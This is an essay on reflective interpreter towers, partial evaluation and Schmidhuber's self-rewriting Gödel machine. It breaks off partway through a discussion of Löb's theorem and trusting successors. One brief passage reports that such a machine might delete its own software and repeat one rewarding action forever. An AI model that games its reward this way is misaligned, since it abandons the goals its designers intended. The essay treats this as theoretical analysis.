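When the result receives a thunk, it runs the thunk with k as its continuation and mk as the rest of the tower. It thus behaves like a list with k at the front, which is the stack κ : μ in the rule for `meaning`. Two more operations move between levels:

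```
(define shift-up
  (lambda (theta)
    (lambda (mk) (mk theta))))

(define shift-down
  (lambda (d)
    (lambda (k)
      (lambda (mk) (d ((meta-cons k) mk))))))
```

`shift-up` sends a thunk to the metacontinuation. `shift-down` puts the current continuation on the stack and starts d at the level below. They undo each other. If `shift-down` puts k on top of mk and the level below immediately shifts up with θ, substituting the definitions gives

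`((shift-up theta) ((meta-cons k) mk)) = ((theta k) mk)`

so θ runs with exactly the k and mk that were there before.

The endless tower is now an endless stack of continuations. If every level starts with the same continuation κ₀, the tower τ has to satisfy

`τ = meta-cons κ₀ τ`

In words, removing the bottom level from the tower leaves the same tower. A value that a function returns unchanged is called a fixed point, and here τ is a fixed point of the function that adds one level to a stack. Mathematicians have a standard way to construct fixed points, the Y combinator, so Wand and Friedman could define τ without any appeal to an infinite process. In their program each level also has a number, and `(R-E-P n)` is the loop that reads an input at level n, runs it and prints the result:

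```
(define tower
  (letrec
    ([loop
       (lambda (n)
         (lambda (theta)
           ((theta (R-E-P n)) (loop (add1 n)))))])
    (loop 0)))
```

`(loop 0)` is a procedure that takes a thunk. Calling it creates the loop for level 0 and a second procedure, `(loop 1)`, which also takes a thunk. The machine never holds more than one uncalled procedure of this kind for all the levels that no program has reached. That procedure serves the same purpose as the number at the end of G's list.

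### Climbing the tower from a terminal

Wand and Friedman demonstrate the tower in a terminal session with Brown. The session uses a procedure `exit`, which takes a value, reifies the current level and returns the value one level up. `exit` never calls the continuation of the level it left, so that level ends.

| The user types | Brown prints | Levels waiting above |
|---|---|---|
| `(boot-tower)` | `0:: starting-up` | 1, 2, 3, … |
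| `(exit 'foo)` | `1:: foo` | 2, 3, 4, … |
| `(exit 'bar)` | `2:: bar` | 3, 4, 5, … |
| `(exit 'baz)` | `3:: baz` | 4, 5, 6, … |
| `(openloop 'N)` | `N:: starting-up` | 3, 4, 5, … |
| `(exit 'bow)` | `3:: bow` | 4, 5, 6, … |

The first line starts the tower by sending it the value `starting-up`, as though a level below 0 had just ended. At the first `exit`, the metacontinuation is `(loop 1)`, which receives a thunk that returns foo. It creates the loop for level 1 and runs the thunk with that loop as its continuation. The level 1 loop prints foo and waits for input, with `(loop 2)` above it. To the user, level 1 seems to have been waiting all along, although Brown created it only at the `exit`.

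At level 3 the user opens a new loop called N, which puts level 3's continuation on the stack, so leaving N leads back to level 3 and not to level 4. After a level has ended, the user can start a fresh one. Des Rivières and Smith show this in 3-Lisp, where they restart level 1 from level 3. They then open a level numbered 2001, which they can do because the numbers are only labels.

All of Brown's levels share one global environment. A user who climbs to level 1 and sets x to 10 therefore also changes x for any program that later runs at level 0. In *Intensions and Extensions in a Reflective Tower*, Danvy and Malmkjær (1988) corrected this in their language Blond by giving each level its own environment.

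### Does an endless tower have a meaning?

In his interview with Muehlhauser, Steunebrink objected to the infinite tower on the grounds that if there is always more hidden state for a program to reify, the rules by which the whole machine operates must be "unfounded or circular". What level 0 does depends on level 1, which depends on level 2, and the chain never reaches anything that acts by itself.

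For example, when the level 1 interpreter has to add 2 and 3 for the user's program, its code applies the addition procedure to 2 and 3. Level 2 is running that code, so it must now do the addition, and its own code also applies the addition procedure. In a tower with no top, the request goes up forever and no level ever adds anything. Des Rivières compared this to a story in Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which a genie passes a wish up an endless chain of more senior genies.

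Wand and Friedman found a mathematical counterpart to this problem. They considered a more direct definition of the tower, with no metacontinuation, in which each interpreter is started by the one above it. In the lambda calculus, the formal language behind Lisp's `lambda`, that tower is an "unsolvable" term, which in all the standard models has the same meaning as a computation that runs forever without producing anything. Steunebrink's objection is therefore correct about a tower in which infinitely many interpreters actually run one another.

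The definition with metacontinuations avoids this problem. One function gives the meaning of expressions at every level. Wand and Friedman could write it in Scheme as an ordinary recursive function, without using reflection, and it performs addition by using Scheme's own addition. Only the stack of continuations is infinite, and a program can define that stack without building all of it, just as a short program can define the list of all whole numbers without finishing it. Steunebrink accepted this solution. His own system, Sleight, also has a single interpreter and a metacontinuation, an arrangement he called a "reflective bungalow".

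Des Rivières and Smith defined a correct implementation as one that behaves like the limit of a tower of n levels as n grows. For a program of finite degree, the result stops changing once the tower is tall enough to run the program, because adding more levels affects only the speed. No finite tower is tall enough for a program like `climb`, but such a program has no result for an implementation to reproduce.

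### The interpreter that no program can reach

Both solutions leave something that programs can't access. A Brown program can reify its expression, environment and continuation, but not the metacontinuation. Wand and Friedman acknowledged that, for this reason, the direct definition would have suited Smith's approach better if it had worked. In 3-Lisp, programs can't access G, including its list of saved continuations. A program that climbs to level 1,000 reaches another copy of the standard interpreter, run by the same G.

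In the same interview, Steunebrink said that the tower can be infinitely high in theory, but a practical one must have a black-box interpreter at the top, whose internal state no program can reify. That interpreter may run on another program, such as the microcode inside a processor. The series eventually ends at a level that the hardware runs. Des Rivières and Smith remark that there is then no further program, so the question of who runs it does not arise.

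Primitive procedures are one reason a designer can't remove the top by exposing more of the system. Des Rivières and Smith noted that running `1st`, which picks the first item of a sequence, through another level of interpreter only produces a longer computation that itself uses `1st`, so G has to carry out such procedures directly. 3-Lisp's account of itself also leaves out how the machine stores data, handles errors, and reads and prints. If a designer exposed these too, whatever ran the fuller description would still need its own storage.

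A program in a tower can thus replace the rule for looking up variables, but it can't repair a fault in G. If G added large numbers wrongly, the addition procedure would be wrong at every level, and a test that used it at level 5 could miss the error. The program could define its own addition, digit by digit, but it would still depend on G to compare digits and follow the steps correctly. This limit also protects the system. In Sleight, according to Steunebrink, a process can easily cripple itself but can't crash the virtual machine that runs it.

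## What do the extra levels cost, and can the cost be compiled away?

An interpreter takes several steps of its own for each step of the program it runs. Suppose this makes a program c times slower. If a second interpreter runs the first, every step of the first also takes c times as long, so the program runs c² times slower. With n interpreters, the factor is cⁿ. If c is 10, a one-second job takes 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) with three levels and about eleven and a half days with six.

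An implementation like des Rivières and Smith's avoids this slowdown by skipping levels that only run the standard interpreter. The slowdown returns when a program puts its own code at level 1, because that code must then be interpreted. In *Collapsing Towers of Interpreters*, Amin and Rompf (2018) timed a version of Black written in Scheme as it computed the factorial of 9. A changed rule that adds 1 to a counter made the computation about 6.5 times slower. A rule meant to speed programs up would first have to make up for a similar slowdown.

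### Doing the interpreter's work in advance

Much of an interpreter's work depends only on the program's text, which stays the same from one run to the next. Take a tiny language that has only numbers, the variable x and additions. Its interpreter fits in a few lines:

```
(define calc
  (lambda (exp x)
    (if (number? exp)
        exp
        (if (eq? exp 'x)
            x
            (+ (calc (second exp) x)
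               (calc (third exp) x))))))
```

Here `exp` is the program and `x` is its input. `(calc '(+ x 3) 2)` returns 5, after three calls to `calc` and five tests of what kind of expression it has in hand. None of those tests depends on the input. If the program is always `(+ x 3)`, a tool can do the tests once, follow the calls, and keep only the work that needs x:

`(lambda (x) (+ x 3))`

This technique is called partial evaluation, and a tool that does it is a partial evaluator or specialiser. The specialiser has compiled the program into a procedure in the language the interpreter is written in. The procedure behaves like the original program but no longer contains `calc`.

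Yoshihiko Futamura described this link between interpreters and compilers in 1971, and it is now called the first Futamura projection. *Partial Evaluation, Whole-Program Compilation* (Fallin and Bernstein, 2024) explains it as a substitution. An interpreter is a function of two inputs, Interp(Prog, Input). Replacing Prog with a constant program C and simplifying leaves a function of Input alone, which is the compiled program.

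Futamura's other two projections apply the specialiser to itself. With the traditional name `mix` for the specialiser, all three are:

```
mix(interpreter, program) = compiled program
mix(mix, interpreter)     = compiler
mix(mix, mix)             = compiler generator
```

In the middle line, the specialiser has one interpreter built in and accepts any program written for that interpreter, so it works as a compiler. The last line produces a tool that accepts any interpreter and returns the matching compiler.

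The hard part is deciding which steps to do in advance. A specialiser that does every step it can may never stop, or may produce an enormous program by copying the same code into many branches. One that does too few may achieve nothing. Fallin and Bernstein show how this second failure happens with interpreters written as a loop, where a variable marks the current place in the program. A standard analysis considers all passes through the loop together. Because the variable has many different values across those passes, the analysis treats it as unknown, and the specialiser returns a copy of the interpreter.

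Their tool, weval, needs the interpreter's author to add a short annotation so it can analyse each pass separately. It made the interpreter in SpiderMonkey, an industrial JavaScript engine, 2.17 times faster, and the standard Lua interpreter 1.84 times faster after three hours' work. These gains come from removing one level of interpretation in software that people use, and they are much smaller than the tenfold slowdown assumed above.

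### One text that interprets or compiles

Each level of a tower could have a compiler that translates into the language of the next level. The program would then go through one translation per level, and every language in the stack would need its own code generator. Amin and Rompf also point out that this can't work for a reflective tower, where a running program moves back and forth between levels.

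In their method, only the level 1 interpreter generates code. The interpreters above it run normally and pass its code-generating instructions up to a base language. Amin and Rompf designed this language for the purpose and called it λ↑↓. It is a small lambda calculus with two extra operations. `lift` turns a value into a piece of code that will produce that value later, and `run` executes a piece of code. Ordinary operations work on both values and code. For addition, the rules are roughly:

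```
3 + 4              →  7
code(a) + code(b)  →  code(a + b)
```

Adding a plain number to a piece of code is an error, so the programmer has to lift the number first. The full rule also gives each result a name as soon as the code for it exists. For example, lifting the procedure that computes x + x × x produces code that sets t₁ to x × x, then sets t₂ to x + t₁, and returns t₂. The names preserve the original order of the steps and prevent the generated program from repeating any of them, which matters when a step prints something or changes a variable.

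To use these rules, `calc` needs only an extra parameter, `maybe-lift`, and a small change so that it returns `(maybe-lift exp)` for a number instead of `exp`. If `maybe-lift` returns its argument unchanged and x is 2, `calc` still interprets `(+ x 3)` and returns 5. If `maybe-lift` is `lift` and x is a piece of code that stands for the future input, the same `calc` code returns code for x + 3. Amin and Rompf call this property stage polymorphism, where a stage is the time at which a piece of code runs.

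Using one text as both interpreter and compiler is especially useful when the interpreter changes often. Most fast language systems have a just-in-time compiler, which generates machine code while the program runs. Fallin and Bernstein note that such a compiler is a second implementation of the language, and that subtle bugs in these compilers regularly cause security faults in the major JavaScript engines. A program that rewrote its interpreter would have to update a separate compiler to match every time. With stage polymorphism, changing the interpreter also changes the compiler, because both come from the same text.

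Amin and Rompf tested the idea on Pink, a small Lisp with an interpreter of about two dozen lines, written in Pink itself. The interpreter calls `maybe-lift` wherever it creates a number, a procedure or a pair. One setting of the parameter gives an interpreter, `eval`, and the other gives a compiler, `evalc`. When `evalc` compiles the text of a factorial procedure, it returns code for the same procedure. That code names the procedure's intermediate results and contains nothing from the interpreter.

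They then had `eval` run the text of `evalc`, and had a second copy of `eval` run the text of the first. The compiled factorial was the same each time. They state that this holds for any number of levels, and support the claim with experiments and an informal argument, not a formal proof. The extra levels still slow compilation, because they have to interpret the compiler, but this happens once instead of every time the program runs.

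### How a changed interpreter rewrites programs

If the interpreter contains a modification, the compiled program contains it too. Amin and Rompf changed one line of Pink's interpreter so that it logs every look-up of a variable named n. `log` prints a value and then returns it. They compiled this procedure with the modified interpreter:

```
(lambda f n
  (if (eq? n 0)
      1
      (* n (f (- n 1)))))
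```

In Pink, the first name after `lambda` is the procedure's name for itself, so `f` is the factorial. With the intermediate names removed, the compiled version is:

```
(lambda f n
  (if (eq? (log n) 0)
      1
      (* (log n) (f (- (log n) 1)))))
```

For an input of 4, this prints 4, 3, 2 and 1 three times each and 0 once, and returns 24. The modified interpreter has become a program transformer that adds logging to any program. Similarly, an interpreter that passes continuations explicitly turns ordinary programs into ones that do the same. A programmer can thus write a transformation as a small change to an interpreter and get a compiled result, without writing code to search and edit program texts.

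This also works for languages that users build on top of Pink. One example is a pattern matcher, which is in effect an interpreter whose programs are patterns. For the pattern "ab", the compiled matcher contains only tests for an "a" followed by a "b". If a tracing interpreter sits between the matcher and the base language, the compiled matcher also prints which part of the pattern it is trying to match.

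### Compiling when the rules can change

Pink's basic tower has a fixed interpreter at each of its separate levels. Black is harder to compile because its programs can replace the interpreter's rules while running. *Partial Evaluator as a Compiler for Reflective Languages* (Asai, Masuhara and colleagues, 1995) gives this as the reason a conventional Scheme compiler can't handle Black, and uses a partial evaluator instead. *Compiling Away the Meta-Level in Object-Oriented Concurrent Reflective Languages Using Partial Evaluation* (Masuhara, Matsuoka and colleagues) also proposes partial evaluation, for languages in which many objects run in parallel.

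In *Compiling a reflective language using MetaOCaml*, Asai (2014) turned Black's built-in interpreter into a compiler using MetaOCaml, an extension of OCaml with operations for generating code. The compiler used only the original rules, so if a program had replaced the rule for looking up variables, its compiled functions ignored the replacement. Asai left open whether a function could be compiled under the current rules, including rules that the user had changed and perhaps compiled.

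Amin and Rompf showed that it could, with a language called Purple that closely follows Black. A Purple programmer writes `clambda` instead of `lambda` to compile a function under the rules in force at that moment. They tried it on the Fibonacci procedure, with the level 1 counter that reaches 102 for fib(7). The compiled procedure also takes the counter to 102, because its code contains an instruction to add 1 wherever it reads n. They then restored the original look-up rule, reset the counter and ran the compiled procedure again. The counter still reached 102. After they recompiled the procedure, the counter stayed at 0.

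For this to work, Purple's compiled functions have to be able to generate code as well. The counting rule is a compiled function. During interpretation it just counts, but when Purple compiles `fib`, the rule has to act as part of the compiler and produce instructions for `fib`. Purple therefore makes every compiled function stage-polymorphic, like the built-in ones.

Purple gives up some of Black's flexibility in return. Black has a separate continuation for each level, and a program can rearrange the tower by resuming a saved continuation in the wrong place. Purple has one continuation for the whole tower and fixes each level's environment in position.

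Temporary changes don't reach code that is already compiled, either. One of Amin and Rompf's examples is a tool that records calls to chosen procedures while a single expression runs. It can't record calls to a procedure compiled beforehand.

### What the measurements support

Amin and Rompf timed the factorials of 0 to 9 in four systems. They report milliseconds per 100,000 repetitions and don't name the machine. The figures below are for the factorial of 9, converted to microseconds per computation. "Counting" means that a changed rule adds 1 to a counter.

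| System | Interpreted | Interpreted, counting | Compiled | Compiled, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black in Scheme | 137 | 897 | not available | not available |
| Black in MetaOCaml | 1,206 | 2,142 | 297 | not available |
| Pink | 115 | 149 | 7 | 34 |
| Purple | 24,232 | 24,863 | 104 | 199 |

Compilation makes Purple 234 times faster under the original rules and 125 times faster with the counter. Much of this gain comes from how slow Purple's interpreter is. Compared with the old Black in Scheme, which has no compiler, compiled Purple is only 1.3 times faster under the original rules and 4.5 times faster with the counter. These comparisons are rough because the systems run on different languages, but they are a better guide than the factor of 234 to what a programmer would gain by switching from Black to Purple.

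The measurements are also noisy. Compiled Purple appears to take longer to compute the factorial of 5 than the factorial of 6, even though 6 needs more multiplications. The timings confirm that compilation removes the overhead of interpretation, but they don't test how the savings grow with the height of the tower, because the number of levels stayed the same. The evidence for that is the identical code that Pink produced through extra levels.

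All these interpreters are for variants of the lambda calculus. Amin and Rompf had a more ambitious use in mind, such as running a Python program on a runtime built for one kind of processor, with that processor emulated in JavaScript on another kind. They acknowledged that their work still fell short of handling towers of truly independent languages, especially where one level is a logic programming language.

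Two recent papers address parts of that gap. *Multi-stage Relational Programming* (2025) extends code generation to miniKanren, a relational language close to logic programming, to speed up interpreters written in it. *Retargeting an Abstract Interpreter for a New Language by Partial Evaluation* (2025) starts with an abstract interpreter, which analyses programs by running them on descriptions of values, such as "some positive number". It specialises the abstract interpreter to an interpreter for another language, to analyse programs in that language with less overhead.

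*Endogenous Interpretation* (2026) shows more generally that any finite tower of interpreters is equivalent to a single machine whose state combines the states of all the levels. So every finite tower has a single machine it could be collapsed into, but the result doesn't guarantee that this machine will be fast.

### Maude's descent functions

The language Maude reduces the cost of reflection without compiling the levels together. A Maude program is a set of equations and rules for rewriting expressions. Durán, Eker and colleagues (2019) explain in *Programming and Symbolic Computation in Maude* that Maude's underlying logic has a universal theory, a set of rules that can simulate any set of rules, including itself. A Maude program can therefore treat another program as data and run it, much as a Lisp interpreter does.

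Running programs through the universal theory would be slow, because each rewriting step would take many steps of simulation. Maude's META-LEVEL module provides shortcuts called descent functions. For example, `metaReduce` takes a program and an expression, both represented as data, and simplifies the expression with the program's equations. Maude converts the data to its internal form, runs the program on its ordinary fast engine, and converts the answer back to data. The overhead is two conversions, however many steps the run takes.

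Des Rivières and Smith's implementation also shifts work down to a faster level, but it has to recognise the standard interpreter's code by comparing procedures. In Maude, the programmer requests the shift by name, so Maude doesn't need this comparison. But `metaReduce` only offers Maude's usual way of simplifying expressions. A program that wants to choose each step itself can use `metaApply`, which applies one rule at a time, but then it has to do the conversions at every step. Descent functions are therefore most helpful to programs that inspect or generate other programs and then run them under the standard rules, and much less helpful to programs meant to change those rules.

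### When recompiling pays

When a program changes its own interpreter, functions compiled under the old rules keep following them, as the Fibonacci counter showed. Installing a faster look-up rule doesn't speed up functions that are already compiled. If the program withdraws a faulty rule, the fault remains in every function compiled while that rule was in force, and the program may seem repaired because its interpreted parts now work correctly. After each accepted change to the interpreter, the program therefore has to recompile the affected functions or stop using their compiled versions.

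Whether the change is worth that cost depends on how often the program will run. If recompiling takes R seconds, and each run then takes t_new seconds instead of t_old, the number of runs needed to recover the cost is

`N = R / (t_old − t_new)`

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Recompiling the program takes 60 seconds. A run takes 500 milliseconds when interpreted and 20 milliseconds when compiled under the old rules. A proposed change to the interpreter would reduce the compiled time to 18 milliseconds.

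| Decision | Time spent compiling | Saving per run | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile a program that would otherwise be interpreted | 60 s | 482 ms | about 125 |
| Replace working compiled code with the improved version | 60 s | 2 ms | 30,000 |
| Compile ten proposed changes to find one worth keeping | 600 s | 2 ms | 300,000 |

Compiling quickly saves more time than it takes when the alternative is interpretation. But a program that has been improving itself for a while will already have compiled code, so compiling a new version should be compared with continuing to use that code. For a change that makes the program 10 per cent faster, the break-even point is then 240 times further away. If the program has to compile every proposed change to time it, the accepted changes must also make up for the time spent compiling the rejected ones.

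These figures also show why small improvements become harder to justify as a program gets faster. Cutting a further 10 per cent from 18 milliseconds saves 1.8 milliseconds per run, so it takes about 33,000 runs to recover the same 60 seconds. But a change that corrects wrong answers may be worth recompiling for even if the program runs only once more.

A program can spend less time recompiling if it installs several changes before each recompilation, though it is then harder to tell which change helped. It can also recompile only the code that runs most. *Meta-compilation of Baseline JIT Compilers with Druid* (2025) explains that virtual machines with several ways of running code often compile only the common paths and leave rare ones to the interpreter. If a tenth of the code accounts for nearly all the running time, recompiling only that part might take 6 seconds instead of 60, and saving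 2 milliseconds per run would make up for that time after 3,000 runs.

Another option is to have two compilers. *A Lightweight Method for Generating Multi-Tier JIT Compilation Virtual Machine* (2025) describes how to generate both a lightweight compiler and a heavyweight one from interpreter definitions. A self-improving program could use the lightweight compiler straight after a change and use the heavyweight one only for functions that run often.

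These methods save time only if the program can identify which compiled functions a change affects. A new look-up rule affects nearly all of them, while a new rule for `if` affects those that contain an `if` and any into which the compiler has copied such a function. A program that keeps no record of these dependencies has to recompile everything to be safe. Just-in-time compilers face a similar problem when an assumption behind their code stops being true, and they respond by discarding the code and going back to the interpreter. Amin and Rompf suggest adapting this technique to reflective towers but leave it to future work, so in Purple the programmer has to remember to recompile.

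## Can a program prove that a change to itself is worth making?

A program may not know how often it will run in future or whether a recompiled version of it gives right answers, and it needs both facts to work out when recompiling will save more time than it takes. A Gödel machine must prove both from axioms before any change takes effect. Schmidhuber proposed the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003) as a general problem solver that can rewrite any part of its software, including the part that looks for rewrites. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about its own proofs.

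The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. The solver interacts with the outside world and can be any existing method, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for a change to the machine's software and a proof that the change is worthwhile. Both programs are stored in one string of bits, s, which also holds the machine's inputs, its outputs and a clock.

A utility function, u, defines what counts as worthwhile. A typical one is

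`u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]`

Here r(t) is the reward at time step t, T is the end of the machine's life, Env is the state of its surroundings, and E is the expected value given s and Env. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine has to find a short round trip through a network. Its only reward comes at time T and equals 1 divided by the length of the shortest route it has found. Searching for proofs leaves the machine less time to search for routes, so u accounts for the time the proof search takes.

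### The axioms

The searcher's proofs start from six groups of axioms:

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | how each step changes the stored bits | the instruction pointer goes up by 1 unless there is a jump |
| Reward | the value of inputs and the cost of actions | total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1 |
| Environment | which inputs can follow which outputs | some unknown but computable probability distribution produces the inputs |
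| Uncertainty and strings | arithmetic, probability and text handling | the usual textbook rules |
| Initial state | what was in storage at the first step | bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | the function u | the sum of expected rewards above |

The initial state includes the initial program, so the program has to contain a full description of itself. Schmidhuber points out that it can do this without containing an infinite series of nested copies, as shown by programs that print their own text.

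These axioms cover more than 3-Lisp's account of itself. A Gödel machine uses them to work out what would happen after a change, whereas a tower gives a program access to its interpreter's present state.

### How the searcher builds a proof

The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, which build proofs with six special instructions. Among them, `get-axiom` adds an axiom to the current proof, `apply-rule` derives a new theorem from two earlier ones, and `delete-theorem` frees storage. `set-switchprog` selects a program, called the switchprog, that would carry out the proposed change. `check` tests whether the latest theorem is the one the machine needs. Proof techniques can alter a proof only through these six instructions, so they can't insert an incorrect step, and the machine doesn't have to verify the proof afterwards.

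The remaining instruction, `state2theorem`, reads part of the machine's storage and adds the contents to the proof as a theorem. For example, a request at step 7,770,000 to read bits 6 to 9 might yield the theorem that they were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The instruction needs the 5,555 steps in between for its own checks. It does nothing if reading the bits would change them, as with the instruction pointer, which moves with every instruction.

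The searcher tries proof techniques in phases and gives shorter ones more time. If the programming language has K instructions, a technique w with l instructions has probability P(w) = K⁻ˡ. In phase i, the searcher runs each technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps, then undoes that technique's effects. If w needs f steps on its own, the whole search needs at most a constant times f / P(w) steps.

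That constant can be enormous. For example, a language might have ten instructions, the machine might carry out a billion steps per second, and a technique might need 1,000 steps to produce its proof. If we ignore the time for undoing, the searcher finds the proof within about two seconds when the technique is 6 instructions long. The limit rises to about 26 days for 12 instructions and about 75,000 years for 18.

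Schmidhuber claims only that his search has an optimal order of complexity, which ignores constant factors. As a remedy, he lets the machine rewrite the searcher as soon as it proves that a faster one is worthwhile. But the original searcher has to find that first proof at its original speed. He ends the paper by asking which useful theorems a designer should add as axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them.

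### The target theorem

`check` looks for a theorem of the following form, in which t₁ is a time step in the near future:

`u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]`

The machine runs the switchprog if the switchbit is 1; otherwise the current software keeps running and searching for other changes. The target theorem therefore compares switching now with continuing to search. Once the machine has proved this theorem, `check` confirms that there is still time before t₁, sets the switchbit to 1, waits for t₁ to pass, and hands control to the switchprog.

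This condition is stricter than requiring the change to be better than never changing at all. Suppose that utility is minus the number of seconds the machine spends computing, and that the axioms guarantee 50,000 more runs of a program that takes 20 milliseconds. Change A takes 60 seconds to recompile and reduces each run to 18 milliseconds. It saves 100 seconds over those runs, a net gain of 40 seconds.

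But suppose the searcher is about to find change B, which also takes 60 seconds to make and reduces each run to 10 milliseconds. Waiting for B saves 500 − 60 = 440 seconds. Making change A now and B a moment later saves only 500 − 120 = 380 seconds. The target theorem for A is then false, even though A would improve the current program.

A proof only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either. Schmidhuber adds that limited changes are often easier to justify than total rewrites. In his example, a machine has an empty fridge at 8 p.m., and the shops close in half an hour. It can prove that it should set off for the supermarket now and work out the details of the route later.

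He also gives a relaxed version of the target theorem that replaces > with ≥, so the machine makes any change it can prove will do no harm.

### What the Fibonacci change would require

Black let a program install a rule that stored past results, which helped `fib` but broke procedures such as `next` and `now`. A Gödel machine would first need to prove that the change was worth making. A narrower rule could store results only for `fib`.

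The proof has to show that `fib` has no side effects, meaning that running it changes no variable, prints nothing and reads no input. It also has to show that the result depends only on n. For whole numbers, both follow by induction. If n is 0 or 1, the body compares n with 2 and returns n. For a larger n, the body calls `fib` on two smaller numbers. If those calls return the right values and have no side effects, the same is true of the call for n, which only adds their results. The same argument fails for `next` because its body contains `set!`, and for `now` because its result depends on the clock.

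The table starts empty, so it contains no wrong results at first. Each new entry comes from running the body of `fib`, which is correct by the induction, so every stored result is the one the body would have returned.

Both arguments assume that `fib`, `+`, `-` and `<` keep their meanings. In Black these are variables that other code can redefine, so the proof has to cover the rest of the program and any changes that the machine may make later. A designer could weaken this requirement with a rule that empties the table whenever one of these names changes, but the proof would then have to show that every redefinition triggers the rule.

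The last part concerns the work that the table adds. With the table, fib(20) still takes 39 calls, each of which may search up to 20 stored results, for at most 780 comparisons. If users only ask for fib(1), the table adds work without saving any. The axioms about the environment must therefore cover the requests the machine will receive.

Such a proof covers every n and every state of the program, which no list of test runs could do. But it is much longer than the change it justifies, even though `fib` is about as simple as a useful procedure gets.

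### The global optimality theorem

A program that accepts one improvement after another can get stuck with a version that no single step improves, even though a much better version exists. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem addresses this problem. The theorem holds if the utility function can be stated formally and the axiom system is consistent, meaning that it contains no proof of a contradiction. In that case, if the machine makes a change because it has found a target theorem, starting that change has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

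The proof is short. "Searching on" includes everything the searcher might find later, so the target theorem compares the present change with all those alternatives. If waiting for a better change were worthwhile, the theorem would be false, and a sound system couldn't prove it. Change A above is an example.

"Globally optimal" therefore means better than waiting, given this searcher, these axioms and this utility function. The new program need not be the best one possible. If the searcher would need a thousand years to find an excellent program, a mediocre change now can satisfy the theorem.

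The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever change itself. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can't prove some true statements, and the statement that a change is useful may be one of them. A machine with limited time and storage must also skip changes whose proofs are too long for it. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this because he thinks people can't do much when no proof exists either.

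Consistent axioms are also not enough for the machine to do well in the real world, because they can still be false. If the axioms imply 50,000 more runs but users make only 1,000, the machine can correctly derive that change A is worthwhile and lose 58 seconds by making it. Schmidhuber accepts that real hardware makes errors and suggests a version in which theorems hold only with some probability.

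The utility function itself can change too. In Schmidhuber's design, a machine cannot raise its score by adopting a new function that promises huge rewards, because the target theorem uses the present function to judge the change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) gives a similar condition for a wider class of agents. Self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates its consequences and judges them by its current utility function.

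This protects whatever function the designer wrote, good or bad. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments the machine would maximise its reward by deleting most of its software, including the proof searcher, and repeating one rewarding action forever.

### Steunebrink's attempt to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber began by building a virtual machine on which a Gödel machine could run. Their 2011 paper drew on that work and described how different ways of searching for proofs lead to a family of designs. *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* followed in 2012. The platform became Sleight, a compiler for Scheme and a virtual machine that runs the compiled code.

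A Gödel machine needs axioms that describe what each instruction does. In an endless tower, those axioms would always refer to another level, so proofs would have no starting point. In Steunebrink's "reflective bungalow", a designer has to describe only the single interpreter and the operations on its metacontinuation. Sleight also stores all code in variables, so a running program can read and replace its own source code the same way it reads and replaces data.

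Another problem was when a program could inspect itself. In his interview with Muehlhauser, Steunebrink imagined a machine that works all day and may inspect and adjust any part of itself every night at 2 a.m., but can't choose a different time. Sleight divides a program's operation into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. By his account, this gives an average desktop computer about 50 million opportunities per second to start inspecting a process.

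By default, Sleight stops a process while another part of the program inspects it. A programmer can instead keep a pointer to the process's state and let the process resume at once, so the state changes during the inspection. If a process inspects itself this way, each instruction that reads the state also changes it. Steunebrink was unsure whether this was a powerful ability or "merely dangerous and stupid". It also makes proof search harder, because automated reasoning usually relies on its subject not changing.

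Sleight can run several processes at once, as the design requires. Steunebrink planned a Scheduler to divide time between the solver and Searcher. Searcher can modify the Scheduler too, so the machine could use a proof to change how much time it spends searching for proofs.

In 2013 Steunebrink was still working on how to encode Sleight's rules of operation in a program that Sleight runs. These rules correspond to Schmidhuber's hardware axioms, and without them Searcher has no premises for its proofs. According to the encyclopedia article *Gödel machine*, nobody has built a full implementation. Sleight therefore showed that a program can have fine-grained access to itself, but gave no evidence of how often a real Gödel machine would find a target theorem. Steunebrink doubted that someone could simply run such an "ultimate algorithm" and wait. He expected that people would have to test and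 correct the system as it grew, much as they do with children.

### Löb's theorem and the successor

Steunebrink named one theoretical hurdle, Löb's theorem. It affects the change a Gödel machine would most need, a better proof searcher. Suppose the searcher keeps proving the same small results, and a switchprog would give it a table of results already proved. This is the Fibonacci change applied to the searcher. The new searcher uses the same axioms and rules but works faster, so a person would probably accept it at once.

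Write T for the machine's theory, meaning its axioms and rules of proof. "T ⊢ φ" means that T proves the statement φ, and □φ is the statement, written in T's own language, that T proves φ. The theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is:

`If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ`

A theory can prove "if I have a proof of φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency:

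1. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ.
2. Form a new theory, S, by adding "φ is false" to T as an axiom. In S, φ is false, so by step 1 S proves that T has no proof of φ.
3. If S contained a contradiction, T could prove φ by assuming the opposite and deriving that contradiction. "T has no proof of φ" therefore amounts to "S is consistent".
4. S thus proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem S is inconsistent.
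5. By step 3, T proves φ.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley examined how the theorem affects a simplified Gödel machine. Their machine has a default action. An untrusted routine may suggest a different action, along with a proof in T that this action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The machine checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the default.

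Now let the suggested action be to become a successor of the same kind, which will check proofs in a theory T′. The machine has to prove that the successor will do at least as well as its own default action. The natural argument runs like this:

1. The successor's code shows that it will either take its default action or take some action a for which it has a valid proof in T′.
2. If it takes the default action, it does exactly as well as the default.
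3. If it takes action a, then T′ proves that a is at least as good as the default.
4. Whatever T′ proves about such actions is true.
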